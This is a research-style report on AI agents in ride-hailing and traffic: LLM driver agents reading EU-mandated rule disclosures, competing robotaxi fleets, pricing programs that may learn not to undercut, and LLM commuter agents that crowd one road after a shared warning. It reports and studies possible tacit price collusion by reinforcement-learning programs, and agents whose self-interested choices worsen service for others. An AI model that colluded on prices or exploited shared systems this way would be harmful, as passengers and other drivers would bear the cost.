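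In the mixed fleets, 100 or 250 of the 500 drivers used agents and the rest complied. With the rules disclosed, daily results changed as follows compared with a fully compliant fleet:

| Drivers with agents | Policy | Each driver with an agent | Each compliant driver | Platform | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Reactive | +$7.10 | −$2.70 | +$1,170 | +0.4 points |
| 100 | Anticipatory | +$90.40 | +$2.70 | +$5,070 | +2.2 points |
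| 250 | Reactive | +$5.90 | −$6.50 | +$4,160 | +0.6 points |
| 250 | Anticipatory | +$72.90 | +$2.20 | +$9,470 | +4.3 points |

With 250 agents under the reactive policy, drivers who use them gain about $1,500 in total and compliant drivers lose about $1,600. The platform still benefits, mainly because agents decline offers that it would otherwise have to pay for. Under the anticipatory policy, the agents' extra fares come from additional passengers, so compliant drivers lose nothing compared with a fully compliant fleet.

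In the anticipatory fleet with 250 agents, however, disclosure cut each compliant driver's gain from $9.60 to $2.20 a day and lowered the platform's profit by about $820.

Each agent also becomes less useful to its owner as more drivers adopt agents. Under the anticipatory policy, the daily gain per driver falls from $87–90 with 100 agents to $51–56 with 500. Under the reactive policy, it falls from $7–21 to at most $3. The gains shrink because the agents compete for a limited number of unserved requests.

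Only about a third of drivers' unpaid moves start in quiet or middling zones, but these account for at least three-quarters of the income advantage that Wang and Fielbaum measured over the two hours after a move. The rest start in busy zones, where the driver would probably have found a passenger soon anyway.

### Worse service in the three-zone model

Manhattan is a real counterexample to the idea that self-interest always degrades a shared service. The small model shows how much that result depends on the setting. These are the shares of requests served:

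| Policy | Language model | All drivers comply | Agents, rules hidden | Agents, rules disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Jev | 50.8% | 41.5% | 51.8% |
| Reactive | Haiku | 50.8% | 32.3% | 48.2% |
| Anticipatory | Jev | 59.2% | 43.7% | 57.8% |
| Anticipatory | Haiku | 59.2% | 29.7% | 48.0% |

Agents served fewer passengers than compliant drivers in seven of the eight cases. The worst result came from Haiku under the anticipatory policy with the rules hidden, where the service rate halved, drivers' income fell by about 40% and the platform lost more than 90% of its profit.

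One likely reason is that drivers in the small model cannot take passengers while they move. The Haiku agents in that worst case made almost 13 unpaid moves each in a day of 36 periods, and each move took at least one period. In Manhattan, drivers who move on their own remain available, so a pointless journey does much less harm to the service. Wang and Fielbaum also note that the anticipatory plan works well in the small model, so an unpaid move tends to take a driver away from where they are needed under the plan.

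Disclosure raised the service rate here by 10 to 18 percentage points, as agents made fewer unpaid moves, and drivers' income rose in all four comparisons. The platform's profit rose in three of them and fell for Jev under the reactive policy. Under that policy, the platform's profit was highest when drivers made about ten unpaid moves each, enough to fill gaps in the plan without missing many passengers. Jev agents were already near that number at 9.4, and disclosure reduced their moves to 4.9. Haiku agents moved closer to it, dropping from 15.0 to 10.9.

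A platform that tracked only its profit could miss the decline in service. When Jev agents with hidden rules replaced compliant drivers under the reactive policy, profit rose from 7.8 to 17.8 in the model's units, while the service rate fell by nine percentage points. Declined offers cost the platform nothing, and a shortage of drivers raises fares.

### How far the results reach

The gains in Manhattan depend heavily on the benchmark, a compliant driver who stays in an empty district for hours unless the platform sends a request or an offer. Few human drivers would do this. Wang and Fielbaum chose this benchmark because they had no validated model of how people act on disclosed rules, and because operators usually design rebalancing policies for drivers who obey. The benefit from agents would probably be smaller relative to ordinary drivers, who also leave quiet areas. Comparing agents with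 compliant drivers also doesn't measure the price of anarchy, which would require a comparison with the best achievable outcome.

Every agent in Manhattan ran on Jev, and another model might behave differently there. Haiku moved more than Jev in all four small-model cases and served fewer passengers. Wang and Fielbaum say they used only Jev in the city because both models responded to disclosure in broadly the same way and Jev costs less than a tenth as much per decision. The similar responses justify relying on Jev for the findings about disclosure more than for the comparison with compliant drivers, where the two models differed widely.

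The wording of the rules may also matter. Acceptance of offers rose by 52 percentage points under one policy and 54 under the other, which suggests that the agents were responding mainly to the five paragraphs the policies share. In the Manhattan version, one of these paragraphs states that an offer always pays more than the drive costs, which is true but leaves out the passengers a driver might miss on the way. When 100 drivers used agents under the reactive policy, disclosure reduced the income of each by $13.70 a day, even though the other 400 drivers behaved as before. An agent that made perfect use of the rules should rarely lose income by reading them. A platform that writes its own disclosure could perhaps steer drivers' agents through its wording.

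Because all 500 agents run on the same model, they might also herd. Wang and Fielbaum measured how much more often drivers in the same zone made the same move than chance would predict, with 0 meaning no more often. After disclosure, the figure rose from about 0.02 to just under 0.05 overall, and from 0.09 to about 0.2 at 8 p.m. The anticipatory policy earned its highest profit in the run with the most herding, so herding did no visible damage there. Under the reactive policy, the platform might pay drivers to go to zones that unpaid drivers are already heading for, because it does not count those drivers until they arrive. Wang and Fielbaum did not test this.

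The simulation's design rules out some harmful strategies. The agents remember only the half-hour of history in each prompt, so they cannot learn from one day to the next or build up a tacit agreement. Wang and Fielbaum note that pricing agents based on an earlier model, GPT-4, reached prices above the competitive level in an experiment where they kept notes. Drivers in the simulation also cannot log off, so they cannot create false shortages, although they can read in the disclosed text that removing one available driver raises fares at least as much as adding one request. Passengers never respond to fares, so high fares do not reduce demand.

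### The disclosure law and its missed deadline

The rules that the agents read follow Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It requires platforms to tell workers what kinds of decision their software makes or supports, which data and main parameters it uses, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's behaviour affects the decisions. Wang and Fielbaum interpret this as requiring platforms to disclose the parameters and the logic, but not the formulas.

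The explanation must be in writing and in clear, plain language. Workers must receive a concise version by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions, and they can request a detailed one. The duty covers software that affects access to work and earnings, including the price of individual assignments. It applies to self-employed drivers as well as employees. But the directive defines a platform worker as an individual, so a company that supplied driverless cars to a platform could not claim the same right.

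Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a way to contact one another privately and forbids platforms from monitoring those conversations. This helps workers to organise, but drivers who know how the fare responds to a shortage could also use the channel to agree when to create a shortage. The simulation does not model this, because its agents cannot communicate.

The EU Platform Workers Directive binds companies through national laws, which member states had to bring into force by 2 December 2026. On 27 October, Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that no country had fully done so. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only countries that had. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that the country would miss the deadline.

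Lithuania also met the deadline, according to a Hungarian news report from 4 December, 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. In August, Szabová (2026) expected the main provisions of the Czech law to apply from 1 January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Drivers in most of the EU therefore still had no national version of Article 9 to rely on when the deadline passed.

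The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take countries that delay to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late, according to Human Rights Watch. Platforms that break the disclosure rules also face fines, up to the maximum that EU data protection law sets for its most serious infringements.

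National laws will differ in how far they go. In July, dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reported that the ride-hailing company Bolt welcomed Estonia's decision to adopt only the minimum. Even this minimal bill would entitle drivers to know how algorithms affect the allocation of work and pay. Bolt's drivers in Estonia may therefore be among the first who can give an AI assistant an official account of the rules they work under.

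## Robotaxi fleets that compete for the same riders

A robotaxi company directs all its cars, so it has no reason to make them compete for the same passenger. But when two companies serve one city, each sends its own cars to its own customers, even if a rival's car is closer. Splitting riders between fleets this way can add empty driving. Competition can make up for this by lowering fares, unless the companies' pricing programs learn to stop undercutting each other.

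### Where fleets overlap

By November 2026, Tesla and Alphabet's Waymo both offered robotaxi rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla went from 42 autonomous cars on the Texas register in May to more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months.

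Waymo's driverless rival in San Francisco is Amazon's Zoox. By early September, Zoox had started charging for rides in Las Vegas but was still carrying San Francisco passengers for free, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox, Alphabet’s Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*. The two companies overlap less in Los Angeles County, where Zoox so far carries only employees and their friends and families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Tesla's ride-hailing cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have human drivers.

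Passengers in San Antonio book a Waymo in Waymo's app and a Tesla in Tesla's. In selected markets, Uber's app offers driverless cars alongside human-driven ones, according to *Robotaxi Service Expansion*. That gives a robotaxi company access to Uber's customers, but it does not by itself pool the company's cars with those of a rival such as Tesla.

### How much driving is empty

Robotaxis drive empty while they reposition, wait for a request or travel to a pick-up. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) totalled these miles for Waymo in California from August 2023 to December 2025, using the company's reports to the state regulator. Only about 54% of the 86 million miles driven had a passenger on board. The share rose from 36% in the first month to 55–57% in mid-2025, then levelled off.

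Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests three possible explanations, which the data cannot distinguish: the fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been preparing for new areas, or a pause in freeway driving may have left them badly spread out.

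Human drivers also drive many miles without passengers. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) reports a comparison by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans. Waymo cars in California drove 0.71 empty miles for every passenger mile (42% of all their miles), while Uber and Lyft drivers in New York drove 0.49 (33%). The two places have very different densities, so these figures are weak evidence of which kind of car would drive emptier in the same city.

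Competition between robotaxi companies can explain very little of Waymo's empty driving in California. Regulatory filings compiled in Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity* show that Zoox drove about 76,000 miles there in June 2026, less than 1% of Waymo's monthly average that quarter. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) examines another cause of empty driving, the return to depots to charge, which Waymo's cars would have to make even without rivals. The empty share of Zoox's driving fell from 75% in January to 57% in June as its monthly rides more than doubled. This is consistent with small fleets driving empty more often than large ones, though a new service has other reasons to drive without passengers.

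### What splitting the riders costs

Suppose a city has two zones ten minutes apart. Fleet A has an idle car in the east and a customer in the west, while fleet B has an idle car in the west and a customer in the east. If each fleet dispatches its own car, the two cars drive a total of 20 minutes to reach their customers, who each wait ten minutes. A shared dispatcher would assign each customer the car in their own zone, eliminating the pickup driving.

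That arrangement is the worst case. If each car and each customer is equally likely to be in either zone, pickup driving for the two rides averages a total of 10 minutes with separate dispatch and 7.5 minutes with common dispatch, a saving of 1.25 minutes per ride. Common dispatch saves no time when, for example, both cars are in the east and both customers are in the west.

The saving from common dispatch shrinks as fleets grow, because surpluses and shortages within each fleet increasingly cancel out. With 100 idle cars and 100 customers per fleet, the average pickup drive takes 34 seconds with separate dispatch and 24 seconds with common dispatch. Two large fleets in a dense city therefore lose much less time per ride by dispatching separately than two small fleets do.

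*Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate for three real cities, using taxi records to simulate demand between 7 and 8 p.m. The simulations gave the same total number of cars to either one operator or two. In one set of runs, fares stayed at their historical level and the operators' programs learned only where to send idle cars. A car in the model can pick up passengers only in its current region, so it must drive empty to another region before it can serve riders there.

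| City | Cars | Empty moves, one fleet | Empty moves, two fleets | Increase | Extra moves per 100 riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 374 | 524 | 594 | 13.4% | 7.2 |
| Washington DC | 1,096 | 1,086 | 1,222 | 12.5% | 3.2 |
| Southern Manhattan | 650 | 296 | 338 | 14.4% | 1.2 |

The percentages are similar, but the cost per rider is about six times as high in San Francisco as in southern Manhattan, where demand is more even and cars need fewer empty moves to begin with. Splitting the service between two fleets changed the number of riders served by less than 1.5% in each city, and average waits stayed the same or got slightly shorter. Combined profit fell by about 2% in Washington and Manhattan but did not fall in San Francisco.

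### Two programs that learn fares and positions

In the main experiment, Toft and colleagues let the operators set fares as well. Every three minutes, each operator's program sets a fare for each region, up to twice the historical fare, and distributes its idle cars. Simulated passengers choose between the two operators and another means of transport based on the fare, the travel time and their wage. Those who choose an operator give up if they don't get a car within six minutes.

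The programs use reinforcement learning, which means that they try different actions and gradually favour the ones that earn more. The reward is fares minus the cost of passenger trips and empty moves. Each operator sees its rival's latest fares but not its cars or customers. After 150,000 rounds of training, the results were as follows:

| City | Operators | Average fare (historical = 1) | Riders served | Share of requests served | Wait (minutes) | Empty moves | Combined profit |
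|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | One | 0.88 | 1,274 | 76% | 1.6 | 384 | $12,286 |
| San Francisco | Two | 0.66 | 1,379 | 64% | 1.9 | 324 | $10,415 |
| Washington DC | One | 1.02 | 3,860 | 93% | 0.6 | 956 | $16,816 |
| Washington DC | Two | 0.90 | 4,414 | 78% | 1.7 | 911 | $13,461 |
| Southern Manhattan | One | 1.02 | 3,528 | 80% | 1.7 | 361 | $18,504 |
| Southern Manhattan | Two | 0.96 | 3,561 | 68% | 2.0 | 285 | $17,481 |

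Competition lowered fares in all three cities, by about a quarter in San Francisco, and more people got a ride. However, the low fares attracted many more requests than the cars could serve, so waits grew longer and a larger share of passengers gave up. Toft and colleagues attribute the longer waits to fragmented fleets. But splitting the fleet did not lengthen waits in the runs with fixed fares, which suggests that the extra demand was the main cause.

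The model probably overstates this decline in service. Its passengers ignore the expected wait when they choose an operator, so an operator loses no future customers by attracting people it cannot carry. Real passengers who waited and never got a ride would be more likely to try the other app next time.

Two operators also made fewer empty moves than one, whereas with fixed fares they made more. A likely reason is that lower fares attract more customers near each car and make it less worthwhile to drive elsewhere for the next one. Price competition can therefore offset the extra driving that fragmentation causes.

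Both operators in Manhattan sent their cars towards the busiest regions, although one concentrated on them more than the other. When the researchers made wages differ between regions, both operators moved cars from poorer areas to richer ones and raised fares. When one operator had a tenth of the cars, it charged 1.10 times the historical fare, while its rival charged 0.93 times. The two fleets together then made 312 empty moves instead of 285.

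The comparison with a single operator depends on how well the programs were trained. In Manhattan runs where the programs set fares but did not reposition cars, two operators together earned $18,632, while a single operator earned $17,004. The single operator could have charged the same fares with the same cars, so its program probably failed to find the most profitable fares. Imperfect training may also explain some of the other differences between one and two operators.

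### Rivals that divide a city

Ghosh and Berry (2022), in *Competition among Ride Service Providers with Autonomous Vehicles*, reach a less favourable result with a game model, which calculates the equilibrium instead of training programs to find it. With fares measured as a fraction of the most that anyone would pay, the number of passengers who choose operator 1 on a route is

D × (1/2 − p₁ + p₂/2),

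where D is the number of potential passengers and p₁ and p₂ are the two fares. If a trip costs 0.1 and cars are plentiful, each operator does best to charge 0.40 when the other does the same. If operator 2 abandons the route by charging the maximum of 1, the formula becomes D × (1 − p₁), and operator 1 can charge 0.55, as it would if it had no rival.

The researchers applied the model to a city with two clusters of ten locations each. When few passengers travelled between the clusters and fleets were small, each operator served one cluster and charged almost the single-operator fare. The operators divided the city this way without any agreement, because each earned more by using its few cars where it faced little competition. Fares fell when more passengers crossed between clusters, and they were far below the single-operator level when each operator had 800 cars.

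Two features of the simulation help produce the division. When travel between clusters is rare, each operator starts with most of its cars in a different cluster. Cars are also so scarce in the small-fleet runs that fares reach 0.7 or more. Even a single operator with cars to spare would charge only 0.55, so part of what looks like market power is a shortage of cars.

Toft and colleagues likewise found that fares depend on the number of cars. As the two Manhattan fleets grew from 450 cars in total to 1,250, fares fell from 1.04 to 0.71 times the historical level. In San Antonio, Waymo and Tesla both serve downtown and the north, so their service areas don't split the city between them. But whether a passenger really has a choice depends on where each company keeps its idle cars, which a map of service areas doesn't show.

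### Programs that learn not to undercut

Two operators can serve the same streets and still charge high fares. The earlier example of German petrol stations suggested that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Zai and Berry (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion*, for a market where firms share a resource that slows as more customers use it. Their example is cloud computing, but robotaxi fleets share roads in a similar way.

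Each firm's program uses a form of Q-learning. It estimates how much each price p will earn in the long run in each situation s, and corrects the estimate Q after every round:

new Q(s, p) = old Q(s, p) + α × [revenue + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q(s, p)].

Here α sets how fast the program learns and γ sets how much weight it gives future revenue. The situation is the prices all firms charged in the last K rounds. A neural network makes the estimates, and the program sometimes tries a random price to look for a better one.

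A numerical example shows why memory matters. Suppose that a price p attracts 100 × (1 − p) customers, who all choose the cheaper of two firms or split evenly if prices are equal. If both firms charge 0.35, each earns 11.4. A firm that cuts its price to 0.25 wins every customer and earns 18.75, a gain of about 7.4. If the rival responds and both end up at 0.15, each earns 6.4 per round, which is 5 less than at 0.35. The firm that cut its price therefore loses money overall if the low price lasts two rounds or more. A program that encounters this response often enough will assign a lower value to undercutting, and the high price can persist although the firms never communicate.

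Programs with no memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut because they have no record of it. In Zai and Berry's experiments, two such programs settled at 0.15, the higher of the two single-round Nash equilibrium prices. With more memory, prices were sometimes higher, though still well below the level that would maximise joint revenue. When two programs had a memory of two rounds and stopped experimenting sooner, they settled at about 0.35.

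A third firm brought the price down to 0.05, the lowest allowed, because it made cutting the price profitable. In the example, two firms that charge 0.15 earn 6.4 each, and a firm that cut its price to 0.05 would earn only 4.75. With three firms charging 0.15, each earns 4.25, so a firm would earn more by cutting to 0.05. Even with three firms, prices could rise again with less experimentation.

Prices may have stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before discovering that a lower price would earn more, rather than because they learned to retaliate. Longer memory makes this more likely too. With ten possible prices for each of two firms, a program has 100 situations to learn about if it remembers one round and 10,000 if it remembers two. Zai and Berry do not report forcing one program to cut its price and observing the other's response, a test that would help separate the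 two explanations. Passengers would pay too much in either case, but a regulator looking only for retaliation would miss programs that had learned badly.

Toft and colleagues saw no sign of such restraint, since fares were lower with two operators than with one. Hiding rivals' fares from the programs hardly changed their profits in Manhattan, which suggests that they were not using those fares to punish price cuts. Tacit collusion between robotaxi fleets is therefore a plausible risk, but these experiments have not demonstrated it.

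### What a city could change

The simplest policy is open entry, which lets any company that meets safety rules run cars. More rivals make it harder to keep fares high, as the third firm did in Zai and Berry's experiment. But every new fleet also splits the riders further. In the two-zone example with 200 cars and 200 customers, the average pickup drive rises from 24 seconds with one fleet to 34 with two and 48 with four. More cars also mean more empty driving. As the two Manhattan fleets grew from 450 to 1,250 cars, their empty moves rose from 177 to 527 an hour, although they also served two and a half times as many riders.

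One-stop access would keep the companies separate but show all their cars and fares in a single app. In the first two-zone example, both passengers would choose the car in their own zone, and the 20 minutes of driving would disappear. The app would also make it easy for each company to watch its rivals' fares, which its pricing program must be able to do to punish price cuts. The app's owner could charge high commissions or favour one fleet. And passengers who each pick the nearest car do not always produce the least driving. Suppose two cars are at minutes 0 and 10 along a road, and passengers are at minutes 6 and 12. If the first passenger takes the nearer car, at minute 10, the second has to wait twelve minutes for the car at minute 0. The cars drive 16 minutes in total to reach the passengers, but would drive only 8 if the passengers swapped cars.

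Shared dispatch would collect both requests and assign the cars together, which would reduce the total pickup driving from 16 minutes to 8. The dispatcher would need the locations of every company's cars and customers, which rivals normally keep secret. To win a ride, a company could also report a car as closer or more available than it is, so the dispatcher would have to check locations itself. If the dispatcher also set everyone's fares, companies would no longer compete on price. It would be safer to let companies set their own fares and have the dispatcher consider both fare and distance when assigning cars.

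Cities could also charge for empty miles. Open Plans suggests exploring fees on vehicle miles, and Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio that road payments should account for miles driven. A Waymo policy manager argues in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that fleet owners already have a reason to avoid empty driving, because they pay for the energy and wear. But they do not pay for the delay they cause other road users, which a charge could cover. A charge would also give rival fleets a reason to swap customers when each has a car near the other's customer, since neither fleet can avoid the empty trip alone.

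A charge on empty miles alone would not cover cars carrying passengers, which take up just as much road. It could also lead companies to refuse distant customers or leave cars at the kerb, though parking may be better than circling. The same Waymo manager says that modelling the company requested from researchers at two University of California campuses found that waiting at the kerb reduced empty miles by more than 60%. Hunter College and Open Plans doubt that New York has the space. They estimate that robotaxis there would drive another 62,000 miles a day if they spent 25% of their empty time parked instead of the 58% seen in California. A charge on all traffic that varied by place and time would match the cost of congestion more closely, but it would affect many more voters.

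Finally, a city could have a single regulated operator. Kockelman suggests that local governments invite companies to compete for contracts to provide public transport with robotaxis. One fleet avoids the inefficiency of splitting riders among several, but it has no rival to keep fares down, so the contract would have to limit them. The effect on ridership depends on the fare level. In Toft and colleagues' results, a single operator in Washington served 4,182 riders at historical fares and 3,860 when it set its own. In San Francisco it served fewer at historical fares, 961 instead of 1,274, because they were higher than the fares it would have chosen. A company that wins a long contract may also have little reason to improve until the city invites bids again. A single operator is therefore easier to justify where requests are sparse and a second fleet would add many empty trips than in a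 place like southern Manhattan, where a second fleet added about one empty trip for every hundred riders.

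## AI drivers that crowd one road after a shared warning

Cars compete for road space as well as for riders, and many of the people or programs choosing their routes see the same traffic reports. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested how such reports affect language-model agents. Adding one sentence to a traffic tip raised the average journey time from 64 minutes to 95, because nearly all the agents stayed on a crowded road while the other was almost empty. Groups of people who received the same message split almost evenly between the two roads.

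### Two roads and four broadcasts

In the game, 50 commuters each choose one of two identical roads every morning without seeing what the others choose. A road that carries a share s of the commuters takes 20 + 80 × s minutes to travel. The trip takes everyone 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road.

With 25 commuters on each road, one who switched would be the 26th on the other road and take 61.6 minutes, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. At any other split, somebody on the busier road could save time by moving. The even split is also the best achievable outcome, so agents that served their owners well would also share the roads well, unlike in the taxi chase, where each taxi did what was best for itself and the total suffered.

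Each agent is a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The prompt explains the rules, lists the agent's own road and travel time on the last five days, and asks it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. It ends with the day's traffic broadcast, if there is one. The researchers ran each of four versions ten times for 60 days and measured the results from day 6:

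| Broadcast | Mean travel time (minutes) | Agents that change road each day | Agents that take the previous day's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| The previous day's travel time on each road | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 | 7% | 4% |

If every agent tossed a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes, which is better than any of the four.

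Without a broadcast, the agents swung from one road to the other. In one run, they split 29 to 21 on the second day. All 29 on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. Traffic modellers know this pattern well. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a program that moved every trip it replanned to the faster of two identical routes, which made that route the slower one in the next round. The researchers reduced the swings by replanning a smaller share of trips.

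### Why the warning defeats itself

A forecast is self-defeating if the response to it makes it untrue. The warning predicts that many drivers will move to the emptier road, which gives an agent that believes it a reason to stay where it is. Because all 50 agents run on the same model and read the same sentence, nearly all of them stay, and the road they avoid remains empty. The next day's broadcast names that road again and repeats the warning.

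The agents' one-sentence explanations fit this account, although such explanations may not reveal what produced a choice. In one run, 89% of the explanations mentioned crowding or other drivers switching roads. But with the tip alone, only 54% of agents took the road it named, so there was little to warn about.

The agents also failed to learn from their own trips. In groups of 20, the few that tried the emptier road and had a fast trip nearly always went back to the crowded one the next day. After a slow trip, they switched only 3% of the time.

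The crowded state is not a Nash equilibrium. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the busy road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If it alone switched, the other road would have four agents and the trip would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Each of the 47 passes up a saving of almost 69 minutes every day. The agents lose this time because they all make the same mistake, and they would lose less if they pursued their owners' interests more competently.

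### A standing crowd and a swinging one

Average journey times were nearly the same without a broadcast and with the warning, although the agents behaved in opposite ways. The cost formula explains why. If a share p of commuters takes road A, the mean travel time is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80(p² + (1 − p)²).

Let d be the distance from an even split, so that p = 1/2 + d. The two squares then add up to 1/2 + 2d², and the mean travel time is 60 + 160d². Over many days, it is

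60 + 160 × the mean of d².

At a split of 48 to 2, d is 0.46 and the mean is 93.9 minutes. Squaring d removes its sign, so the mean is the same whichever road is crowded. The group therefore loses as much time when 48 agents never leave road A as when 48 agents change roads every morning.

Splitting the mean of d² into (mean of p − 1/2)² and the variance of p distinguishes these cases. For the standing crowd, p is always 0.96, so the first part accounts for all 33.9 minutes above the ideal 60. The variance accounts for all the extra minutes in the swinging crowd, where p averages 0.5. A simpler test is the share of agents that change road each day, which is 7% with the warning and 99% without a broadcast.

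Ezaki and colleagues make a similar split, but use the share of agents that take the road that was emptier the day before. When the crowd swings between roads, nearly all agents do this every day, so the share hardly varies and the swings count as a steady bias in their calculation. This version is better for showing how agents respond to a report. When the broadcast included the previous day's travel times, about 6 of the excess minutes came from the agents' average overreaction, and about 5 from day-to-day variation in how many reacted.

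Swings between roads die down if fewer drivers react each day, but a standing crowd persists until some drivers start to move. In five further runs, the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31. Almost every agent switched to the empty road that day, so the average travel time was 94–100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and the average fell to 67–74 minutes in days 36–50.

### Longer runs, other wordings and other models

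When the researchers extended the ten runs with the warning to 100 days, agents kept crowding one road in all ten. A more strongly worded warning put nearly every agent on one road. One of two milder versions had the same effect as the original, while the other reduced the average travel time to 83 minutes. Adding the previous day's travel times to the original warning lowered the average to 86 minutes. When agents received the tip without the warning, adding those times raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents then followed the tip.

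The results varied more between models. These are averages over five runs each:

| Model | Minutes with tip | Minutes with tip and warning | Share taking the named road, tip | Share taking the named road, tip and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 58% | 21% |
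| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 24% | 13% |

The warning made agents avoid the named road in every row except one. The exception was GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, which avoided the road even without a warning when it used its default level of reasoning. In one such run, 88% of its explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, although the broadcast did not. A model that reasons about what other drivers will do can apparently avoid a road as if it had been warned.

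The researchers call a population frozen if the crowd is large, the same road stays busier for at least ten days in a row, and no more than 20% of agents switch roads each day. No Claude or Gemini population met all three conditions. But three of the five Claude runs with the warning failed only the switching condition, with 20.5–20.9% of agents switching, and Claude's journeys were slow with either message. These models therefore differ less from GPT-5.4-mini than the word "frozen" suggests.

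Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini and hurt Luna, so it is not a reliable fix. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models herded less than others but did not reliably correct themselves. In its 13 experiments, agents recommended songs after seeing earlier recommendations, and they generally followed the crowd more than people did in a comparable study. The agents read lyrics while the people listened to music, which may explain part of the difference.

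### Warning only some agents

The warning can do some good if only a minority of agents receive it. In groups of 20, the researchers gave some agents the tip and warning and the rest the previous day's travel times:

| Agents warned | Mean travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

Agents that see travel times overreact a little, with about 70% taking the emptier road, while only about 4% of warned agents take it. If each kind kept its habits in a mixed group, warning 30% would bring the overall share to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. This calculation roughly identifies the proportion of warned agents that minimizes travel time. However, it underestimates the travel times themselves, predicting 60.2 minutes with five warned agents, because it leaves out day-to-day variation in the share.

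In groups of 50, warning a minority of 12 agents shortened journeys only slightly, to 63.5 minutes from 64.4 when everyone received just the tip. A traffic service would have to know how its users respond before choosing whom to warn, and warning too many is worse than warning nobody.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Journeys averaged 62.0 minutes in the six groups that saw travel times and 61.8 minutes in the six that saw the tip and warning. If all 20 players in a group chose their road by coin toss, the expected average would also be 62.0 minutes.

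People may have balanced the roads because they differed from one another. Some usually took the named road and others usually avoided it, and individuals largely kept their habits from the first half of the game to the second. Of 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size, 98 took the named road on fewer than a tenth of the days. Unlike the people's instructions, however, the agents' prompt asked them to think about how other drivers might react, so the gap might be smaller if both had received the same instructions.

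A further 240 people then shared roads with GPT-5.4-mini agents in 24 groups of 20, all with the tip and warning:

| Agents in the group | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Group average (minutes) | People who take the named road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

The last row is close to the result of a simple calculation. If 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents' road takes 80 minutes and the people's road takes 40. If one agent switched to the people's road, its trip would take 44 minutes.

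People could exploit the empty road without understanding the agents. They tended to switch roads after a slow trip and stay after a fast one. When asked afterwards, they estimated the share of AI players at 63% on average in groups where it was 25%, and at 69% where it was 75%.

With ten agents, the group's average journey time was barely higher than with five, but agents already took nine minutes longer than people. A city that monitored only the average would miss this gap. If owners bore the delays, those who let an agent choose their road would be worse off than those who drove themselves. The experiment had no owners, so it did not test whether they would notice and change agents.

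The crowding increased with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups that the researchers compared. If agents had no effect and the sets were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. However, some sets shared recruitment periods, and counting the sets from each period as one unit leaves too few units for a conventional significance test.

### Choosing what to broadcast

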